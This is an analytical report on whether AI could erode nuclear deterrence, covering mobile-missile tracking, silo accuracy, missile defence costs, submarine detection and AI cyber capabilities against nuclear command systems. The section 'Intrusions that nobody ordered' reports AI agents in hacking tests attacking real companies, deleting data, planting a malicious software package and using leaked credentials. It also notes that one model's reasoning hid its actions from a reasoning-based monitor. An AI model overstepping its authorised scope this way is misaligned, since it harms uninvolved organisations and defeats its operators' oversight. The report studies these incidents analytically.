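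The 95% in this example would come from tests, and nobody can test a classifier against countermeasures that a country is saving for war. Fetter and Sankaran note that countries may never practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime. A long conventional war might give the attacker's programmers time to learn from mistakes, but they probably wouldn't have that chance in the days before a nuclear war.

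### Watching a whole country

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known argument that technology is making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They recommended that the United States improve its means of destroying them. For mobile missiles, they calculated how much of North Korea's road network an attacker could observe. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Lieber and Press assumed that satellites would pass every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would help fill the gaps. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could cover 16 km between passes, so real-time tracking depends heavily on the aircraft.

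Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought that readers could overestimate the danger. He pointed to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that their results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel from mobile launchers in its western desert. The American-led coalition diverted hundreds of air sorties to search for them, largely without success, according to Breaking Defense. Lieber and Press cite the same hunt in the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* and argue that the United States could now do better with radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing. They are probably right, but the coalition was searching for missiles with conventional warheads, so missing some did not risk nuclear retaliation.

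Ordinary cameras in orbit are of limited use because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together about 30% of the time over land. They checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible from orbit at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. An attacker planning a surprise strike could wait for such an hour, but one acting in a crisis might not be able to.

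Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. They could have imaged a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion.

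The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but by Fetter and Sankaran's figures each one surveys about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have covered. Matching that coverage would take about a hundred of them, at $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of surveying a given area has at best halved. However, many small satellites return to the same place more often and are harder to shoot down. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

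*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a more alarming assessment. It argues that a country could already build satellites able to follow trucks across a whole country, even without a lead in AI, and notes that the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028. AI would help by combining images from different satellites and speeding up manufacture.

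Pimpale also sets out what the defender can do, drawing on Thomas MacDonald's 2025 study *Tracking mobile missiles*. Launchers can shelter when satellites pass, or patrol in mountains that block the radar's view. The defender can also jam the radar, deploy decoys or cover roads with metal netting. Pimpale thinks a country could do all this within months. But confining launchers to a few hundred miles of covered road would make a cheap force expensive and restrict it to a known area. The United States considered similar schemes for its MX missile and abandoned them in the 1980s. On this view, surveillance can weaken a mobile force without locating any launchers, though the attacker would still need enough weapons to destroy the covered roads.

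### Silos and accuracy

Silos protect missiles much less than they once did, and AI played little part in that change. In their policy brief, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today, because of better navigation and guidance. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos would have survived in 1985, and about 20 would survive today.

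Accuracy also makes it practical to aim two warheads at each silo. Ludvik explains that when a warhead missed, its explosion could destroy the next one on its way to the same target. If warheads no longer miss, a second can make up for one that fails in flight. If each warhead independently had a 90% chance of destroying its silo, an average of two silos out of 200 would survive.

These figures assume the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. The United States keeps the option of launching its 400 silo-based missiles once both satellites and radars have confirmed an attack. Fetter and Sankaran say this option prevents an enemy from being confident of destroying the missiles.

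Better accuracy may also make an attack more acceptable to the country that launches it. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. He thinks AI could improve guidance enough for very small warheads to destroy the silos, killing tens of thousands. Ludvik notes that in past crises, governments considering an attack on a rival's nuclear arsenal strongly preferred conventional weapons, which he believes can now destroy even silos.

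### Pimpale's argument about costs

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) generalizes Pimpale's longer study. It lists six things an attacker must do to escape retaliation: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the obstacle has been expense, not physics, and that AI could remove it for whichever country leads in AI.

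His measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to cancel out a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence cannot keep up. But if AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork, and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the lagging country still pays $1 million per missile, the defence can outbuild the offence.

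The evidence for such a fall in cost is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration 21% or 22%. Even if AI made both free, building and launching rockets would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require those remaining costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect part of this. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But his illustration assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper.

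The cost ratio also depends on what the missile carries. Ten interceptors at $100,000 each cost as much as one missile. If the defence fires four at every object that might be a warhead, it fires twelve at a missile carrying one warhead and two convincing decoys. Those twelve cost more than the missile, so the attacker regains the advantage.

Pimpale's timetable is less of a problem. He expects AI to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s and to automate much software and design work by the mid-2030s. By late 2026, AI agents already often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pimpale is more doubtful about mass production, which relies on know-how that factories rarely write down and AI cannot easily learn.

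### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence reduces how much the first strike has to destroy. *Defending the United States* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2022) describes the only system that defends the whole country, which has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If their failures were independent, four interceptors would stop one warhead about 96% of the time. The 44 interceptors would be enough to target 11 warheads this way, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

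Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of one of these interceptors from $70 million to about $3 million. But each sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to make construction much cheaper. The price of an interceptor with its silo would therefore fall from about $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. He proposes putting several interceptors in each silo.

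His larger proposal is to place 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, before the missiles release any warheads or decoys. He puts the cost at about $20 billion, half for launching the interceptors and half for making them. The launch estimate assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne and that future reusable rockets will carry cargo for $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,600 today. The manufacturing estimate assumes $100,000 per interceptor, although by his own reckoning a similar American design of the 1980s would have cost about $1 million each in today's money. The total is very sensitive to both assumptions:

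| Launch cost per kilogram | Cost of each interceptor | Total for 100,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $20 billion |
| $500 | $100,000 | $60 billion |
| $100 | $1 million | $110 billion |
| $1,600 | $1 million | $260 billion |

The $500 figure is Fetter and Sankaran's estimate for SpaceX's Starship rocket if reuse reduces the cost of a launch to $50 million. Launches become cheaper mostly through reusable rockets, which have little to do with AI, so a country without an AI lead could benefit too. Interceptors would also need replacing. If they lasted five years in orbit, their owner would have to replace 20,000 a year, which would cost $4 billion on the most favourable assumptions and $52 billion on the least favourable.

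Other analysts are less hopeful. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimated that the Trump administration's proposed Golden Dome programme would need several thousand to tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, depending on the threat, at an upfront cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They judged that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Defense One (2026) calculated that it would take several thousand interceptors in orbit to have two within reach of a single missile. Ten missiles launched together would require ten times as many, and a full Russian or Chinese attack would require hundreds of thousands. Missiles that burn their fuel faster would raise these numbers further.

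Pimpale accepts that an intact arsenal would overwhelm such a defence. He envisages it facing a few dozen warheads left over from a successful first strike. Missiles on mobile launchers would be easier to stop than those on submarines, because each launcher carries one missile, whereas a submarine carries ten to 20 and can fire about one a minute. His rule of thumb is that 10,000 interceptors are needed for each missile fired from the same place, so 100,000 could stop about ten. A submarine with 20 missiles might get half of them through, though more interceptors would come into range as it kept firing.

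Missiles that get past this layer would face interceptors that must collide with a warhead in space. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) notes that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead could also develop countermeasures to these interceptors. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, but says rivals have a strong incentive to hide or falsify the missile tests it would learn from. He also cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

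### Assumptions that decide the answer

Much of the disagreement is about whether the defender has warning. Pimpale considers an attack without warning the most feasible kind, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker needs no AI to find them. But a government that feared such an attack could keep some launchers on patrol at all times. In a crisis it would send out the rest, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who sees the preparations may feel pressure to strike before those launchers leave. Better surveillance could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody can track the launchers after they disperse.

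How quickly each side adapts matters as much. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months, and that turning a sufficient lead into a disarming capability would take two to five years. He expects the lead to grow as AI helps to improve itself and governments guard their secrets more closely. If it doesn't, the lagging country will have similar AI long before the leader has finished building that capability. The defender can also put up netting and decoys within months, without advanced AI. Pimpale argues that the leader can keep inventing answers to these measures, or build its sensors in secret so that the defender doesn't react in time. A network of tracking satellites could conceivably be kept secret by passing it off as a commercial one, but he admits that nobody could disguise a huge fleet of interceptors.

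Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accept that nuclear forces may be vulnerable for brief periods. They doubt that a leader would attack during one, because every part of the attack must work at the same time and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

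Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that no warhead gets through, but the president sees a one-in-five chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 10%. The overall chance of escaping retaliation is then 78%, so the president would be accepting a 22% risk of losing at least one city. Improving the sensors in the model would barely reduce this risk, because most of it comes from doubt about the model. Engineering estimates do not show how much doubt a leader would feel or how much risk he would accept. Ludvik observes that stronger powers considered disarming small nuclear states in several crises but never did so, partly because of conventional deterrence, alliances and norms.

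Engineering estimates also cannot predict how the threatened country will respond. Pimpale thinks it might give in without a fight if the other side's superiority were public and obvious. If governments only believe such superiority is coming, he expects them to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles. It predicted arms races, since building more nuclear weapons is one way to offset better tracking. Fetter and Sankaran believe a capable country could defeat the trackers with camouflage and deception, but they are unsure whether its government would trust those measures enough not to build more warheads.

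## Measurements and estimates of submarine detection

An attacker who destroyed every silo and mobile launcher would still face the enemy's ballistic-missile submarines. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the United States puts a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does. Without its submarines, Britain could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States would depend on silos and bomber bases at known locations.

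Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, notes that sinking a submarine isn't especially difficult once someone has found it. Finding one is harder because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast, and navies build submarines to be quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

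### Sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Its range depends heavily on the submarine's speed. Stefanick reports Chinese calculations from 2021 for the Miyako Strait, a 250 km wide exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific. A microphone array towed behind an American ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A long American array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. The United States might therefore need between 2 and 25 seabed arrays to cover the strait against slow submarines.

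These ranges vary so much because ocean conditions vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has recently raised the noise about tenfold per decade. Warmer water also changes how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found through modelling that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covered.

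AI can help decide whether a faint sound is a submarine or noise. If a sensor network makes a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 10,000, its operators must deal with 100 false alarms an hour. Better software can lower that number without missing more submarines, but it can't recover a sound that faded before reaching the microphone.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, an improvement he calls evolutionary. According to Stefanick, published neural networks still do worse when the signal is weak, and nobody has comprehensively tested how well they work when noise varies from place to place.

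In an example from *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a language model interpreted passive sonar data on a target 25 km away whose signal was only as strong as the background noise. The model gave the correct direction with 99% confidence, but put the distance at 10 km with 81% confidence. Passive sonar generally reveals direction much better than distance, so a hunter usually has to manoeuvre or combine several sensors to locate a submarine.

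Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the sound has to travel to the submarine and back, so the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. Stefanick gives typical ranges of 3.5 to 5 km for one kind of active sonar in the Yellow Sea. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) tested its AI method only on simulated data, at similar distances of 1 to 5 km.

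Navies can make active sonar harder to evade by placing silent receivers away from the transmitter. A submarine's crew then knows where the pulse comes from but not where the receivers are. This arrangement suits a country guarding its own coast, which doesn't mind revealing its transmitters.

### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore reaches only about 2.15 times as far. The manufacturer of a detector for American naval helicopters claims a range of 1,200 metres. Coy estimates that quantum sensors could reach about 10 km at most in the near future, and only if natural and electrical noise did not interfere.

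In practice, noise is the main obstacle. In one experiment, readings from a very sensitive airborne detector still fluctuated randomly by about 0.01 nanotesla after corrections. By Coy's formula, a submarine's magnetic field falls to that level at about 2.7 km. Coy suggests that machine learning might filter out more of the noise, but on these figures even perfect filtering would extend the detection range only to about 10 km. Even with that range, watching the world's oceans would take about a million floating sensors.

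Submarines also leave wakes, which sometimes reach the surface and show up on satellite radar. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detecting a wake drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. AI may find a faint pattern among waves, but only if the wake has disturbed the surface.

*Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) provides real-world evidence on the related problem of detecting wakes by their heat. It used 161,485 infrared frames, collected over three years, of wakes from small uncrewed vehicles. Individual swirls were statistically identical to those made by wind, but the wake as a whole was distinguishable because it followed the vehicle's path. Software that looks for the path could therefore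 detect wakes that software looking for swirls would miss. But the cool layer at the ocean's surface varies by region and season, and the study didn't test large submarines at patrol depth.

Lidar measures reflected laser pulses and doesn't depend on a submarine's wake. Pimpale writes that in clear weather, satellites with lidar could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, a range that includes typical operating depths. Clouds block the laser, which AI can't change, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50% and nearly 80%.

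Lidar also searches slowly. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7 km a second, so Stefanick estimates that it would have to fire some 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. At one joule per pulse, that requires a two-kilowatt laser. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres across, the satellite would search about 250 square km an hour, and every object of similar size could cause a false alarm.

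### From a sighting to a track

A submarine moving at 5 knots (9.3 km/h) could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square km an hour after a sighting. After a day, the area is about 155,000 square km. An attack submarine that travels at 10 km/h and detects targets up to 10 km away on either side sweeps 200 square km an hour. It would need 32 days to sweep the whole area, and by then its target could be far outside it. A single sighting is therefore of little use unless others follow soon after.

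A computer that joins successive sightings into a track can also join false alarms into tracks that look just as real. Stefanick notes that when false alarms are too dense, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power. Navies can then improve tracking only with better or more sensors.

Stefanick also calculated how long a hunt might take. In his example, ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each patrolling a known area of 600,000 square km, with two hunters assigned to each area. He assumes that the hunters detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms, and face no interference. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five within 63 days. Because the targets move, sometimes into water that the hunters have already searched, it takes about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all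 five in that time is 0.95^5, or 77%.

AI might increase the detection range. The chance of finding any one submarine within t days in this example is about 1 − e^(−t/60), and doubling the range changes the 60 to 30. The chances of finding all five are then:

| Detection range | Within 7 days | Within 60 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.002% | 10% | 77% |
| 20 km | 0.04% | 48% | 99% |
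| 40 km | 0.7% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Doubling the detection range would make a big difference in a long conventional war but almost none in a crisis lasting a week. Even these figures overstate the hunters' chances, because the hunters must keep following each submarine they find until they have found the rest.

### Following submarines from port

A navy that detects a submarine as it leaves port doesn't have to search for it at sea. The US Navy detected Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones at the time. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

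Uncrewed underwater vehicles, or underwater drones, might detect submarines more cheaply. Navies are buying them, though mostly for other purposes. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, reports that in March 2026 the American company L3Harris won a contract for a system that lets submarines launch and recover drones through their torpedo tubes. The drones will gather intelligence, detect mines and operate on the seabed.

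A drone would need much more endurance to follow a missile submarine. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone running on hydrogen and oxygen could travel 560 km at 19 km/h (about 29 hours) or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h (about 12 days). A missile submarine can stay submerged for months and reach about 37 km/h. Diesel engines give drones a longer range but make them noisy. A small nuclear reactor would solve the endurance problem, but Stefanick expects that a sufficiently quiet nuclear-powered drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

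Drones could also work in relays, with each one calling a replacement before its energy runs out. If they can signal over 10 km, there must be one every 10 km, or about 100,000 to cover 10 million square km. A range of 20 km would reduce that to 25,000, but it would require a louder signal, which is easier for the submarine to detect. AI can make drones better at navigating and deciding what to do, but it does much less to improve batteries or the range of underwater communication.

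These technologies also help a country hide its submarines, and it can use them close to home. Russia's Surrogat drone, with an advertised range of 1,400 km, can imitate a submarine and lure hunters away. Russia is also developing a seabed sonar system called Harmony, and in 2017 Chinese state media announced an underwater surveillance network costing about $300 million. Fixed sensors like these continuously record local noise, which gives AI programs better training data than a visiting submarine could collect.

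Attack submarines therefore risk being detected before they find a missile submarine. If Chinese sensors detect American attack submarines at twice the rate at which those submarines detect Chinese missile submarines, the sensors will make the first detection two times out of three. A missile submarine can improve China's odds by deliberately leading a suspected follower past the sensors.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

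According to Asia Times, David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, thinks AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. *Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s, and its subtitle describes the task of hiding missile submarines from new sensors as one that may be "insuperable". Its probabilities are structured forecasts made with intelligence-assessment software, not measurements.

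Winter-Levy set out the best case that AI will make the oceans transparent on the 80,000 Hours podcast, though he and Lalwani doubt it will. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar, intercepted signals and reports from spies to find patterns that no single source reveals. Requiring independent sensors to agree would rule out most false alarms. But the sensors must observe the same place at about the same time, which is difficult when a magnetic detector reaches little more than a kilometre.

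More sensors would make submarines easier to detect. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* envisages thousands of uncrewed vessels using AI to help detect and shadow submarines. Pimpale proposes using radar and lidar satellites to find submarines and underwater drones to follow them. He argues, in part, that AI will make such fleets much cheaper to build.

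In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that drones' limited power and communications would make it difficult to track submarines in real time. He draws on the submarine warfare expert Owen Cote, the analyst Jonathan Gates and the retired British rear admiral John Gower. Even at known chokepoints, Horowitz argues, tracking would need so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as AI. Winter-Levy adds that some sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where an enemy could sabotage them. An enemy could also jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines.

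These replies are convincing if AI only processes signals, but AI might also help engineers design better batteries and sensors, or find a new detection method. Winter-Levy acknowledges that possibility. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib caution against assuming that AI able to outperform people at most work would be all-powerful, and argue that it would still face physical limits on how much information reaches a sensor through churning seawater. Those limits are well established, but forecasts that submarines will stay hidden for decades also depend on guesses about future inventions.

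A breakthrough in detection might expose submarines only briefly, before their owner could respond. Winter-Levy cites the precedent of the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines. But a disarming attack would still require finding every submarine at the same time.

DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reported that a Chinese AI system could detect 95% of submarines, and raised the possibility that this was psychological warfare. National Security Journal traces the study to Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. According to Xpert.Digital, the result came from computer simulations. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said such performance would require several layers of connected sensors and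 presumably a lot of data on the target submarines.

China is building some of those layers. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a planned five-layer network stretching from the seabed to space. In August 2025, during joint exercises near Vladivostok, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracking data in real time. This tested part of what submarine hunting requires, but sharing tracking data is easier than collecting it on a quiet submarine trying to hide.

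### Submarines that are easier to find

Sanchez limits his reassuring conclusion to submarine forces that can survive today, and not all forces are equally secure. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick assumes that Russia and China each keep theirs in a bastion, an area of about 3 million square kilometres near home that their navies can defend. If magnetic sensors could detect submarines 10 km away, covering such an area would take about 10,000 sensors rather than a million. An attacker would still have to install them in waters the defender watches.

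It is unclear how noisy China's submarines are. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated its Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula class. Chinese sources said the Jin was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, and newer versions are probably quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be confident of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

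Stefanick's hunt would use 20 attack submarines, ten against Russia and ten against China. The US Navy had only 50 in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would also need them to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

Britain normally keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol, so an enemy might need to find only that one. Under the assumptions of Stefanick's example, two hunters would have a 63% chance of finding one submarine within 60 days, compared with 10% for finding all five. But British submarines are quiet and patrol the open ocean, so the real chance is probably much lower.

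Keeping Chinese missile submarines in a bastion also risks inadvertent escalation. If American forces enter the bastion to destroy Chinese attack submarines, they may also threaten the missile submarines there, and China could mistake a conventional operation for an attempt to disarm it. Stefanick cites a proposal that the United States limit its hunting of Chinese missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduces its conventional advantage.

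### Losing confidence before losing submarines

Navies keep the noise levels of their submarines and the true range of their sensors secret, so outsiders have to rely on old intelligence reports, foreign estimates and physics. The US Defense Department reviewed Stefanick's article before publication, so the article would not have revealed a secret American detection method if one existed. Navies also have good reason to hide a breakthrough, and may benefit from claiming one they haven't made.

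A government can't be sure its submarines are safe just because it hasn't noticed anyone following them. Even if an enemy is very unlikely to be tracking all of them individually, a single secret breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet, just as one failure in a command network could stop every weapon from firing.

Visible preparations for tracking submarines could also raise doubts about whether they can stay hidden. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's submarines, underwater drones and sensors could offset longstanding American undersea advantages. Stefanick finds it reassuring that nobody could build an ocean-wide tracking network in secret, because the other side would have time to develop decoys and jammers. But the other side's government would also have years to worry that these countermeasures might not work, and could adopt riskier nuclear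 postures before the network was able to track submarines.

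## Tests of AI in cyber operations and what they imply for nuclear command

A hidden submarine still needs an order to fire, so an attacker who could block that order by hacking might not have to find the submarine. This makes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) an obvious target, and AI became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. But the main public tests used company networks, industrial equipment and commercial software, which are easier for an intruder to reach and study than NC3.

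### What the tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company network. The hardest of the ranges it has built since, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

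Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The sample is small, and a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. The test conditions are a greater limitation, because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The test therefore shows that the model can find its way through an unfamiliar network, but not that it can do so unnoticed, which an attack on NC3 would usually require.

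Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on "Easy" challenges, 30% on "Medium" ones and 39% on "Hard" ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. Since both did better on Hard than on Medium, the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

OpenAI's own scale rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported that Astra had reached it and had found exploitable flaws in browsers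 and operating systems. But anyone can get a copy of a browser and study it at leisure, which isn't true of a launch-control system.

Other tests involved physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen. AI models met every objective and took just over 16 minutes to move from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls. Command centres rely on similar controls for power and cooling.

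### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI is also finding flaws in software faster than people can repair them. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed, so twice as many recorded flaws would mean about twice as many exploited ones.

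Fixes lag far behind the discovery of software flaws by AI. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was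 new.

Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic said in November 2025 it had stopped what it called the first documented large attack run mostly by AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals. So far the victims have mostly been organisations that neglected basic security. Nuclear command is probably less prone to such neglect than a typical company, although old equipment that nobody dares to update may be an exception.

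### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one system to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. An internal research model stopped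 when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal their actions. But a monitor that relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed what the model did, because that reasoning treated the targets as part of a simulation.

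AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar experience, in which AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. At that rate, 50 runs under the same permissive conditions would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such incident.

The published accounts don't mention any nuclear systems. But if a military sent an AI agent into a rival's conventional network, the agent could also choose the wrong target or go further than its operators intended, and they might not know it had. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. A second search covered about 481 million records. A government accused of entering a rival's nuclear network could therefore sincerely deny it, unaware that its own agent had done so.

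### How far this carries over to nuclear command

Public evidence about the security of NC3 is thin and mostly old. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called perfect network security "impossible", and Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, reports that technical experts broadly agree. Also in 2013, the commander of American nuclear forces said he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and the weapons themselves. Outsiders cannot judge from these statements how hard it would be to break into these systems.

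Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that covert access to nuclear command systems would be extremely difficult. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, expertise in specialised equipment, and rehearsals good enough to convince commanders that the operation would work. The attacker would also have to predict how the enemy's staff would cope when their systems failed, and keep a hidden channel open to monitor progress and send new instructions. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years to prepare, and its target was an enrichment plant rather than a working arsenal.

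AI can search code for flaws and work out a route through a network. But an agent on a cyber range can see the response to each attempt and try again, whereas an intruder on an isolated network may get only one attempt and no feedback. Rehearsing an attack requires a realistic copy of the target, which AI can't supply if the design is secret.

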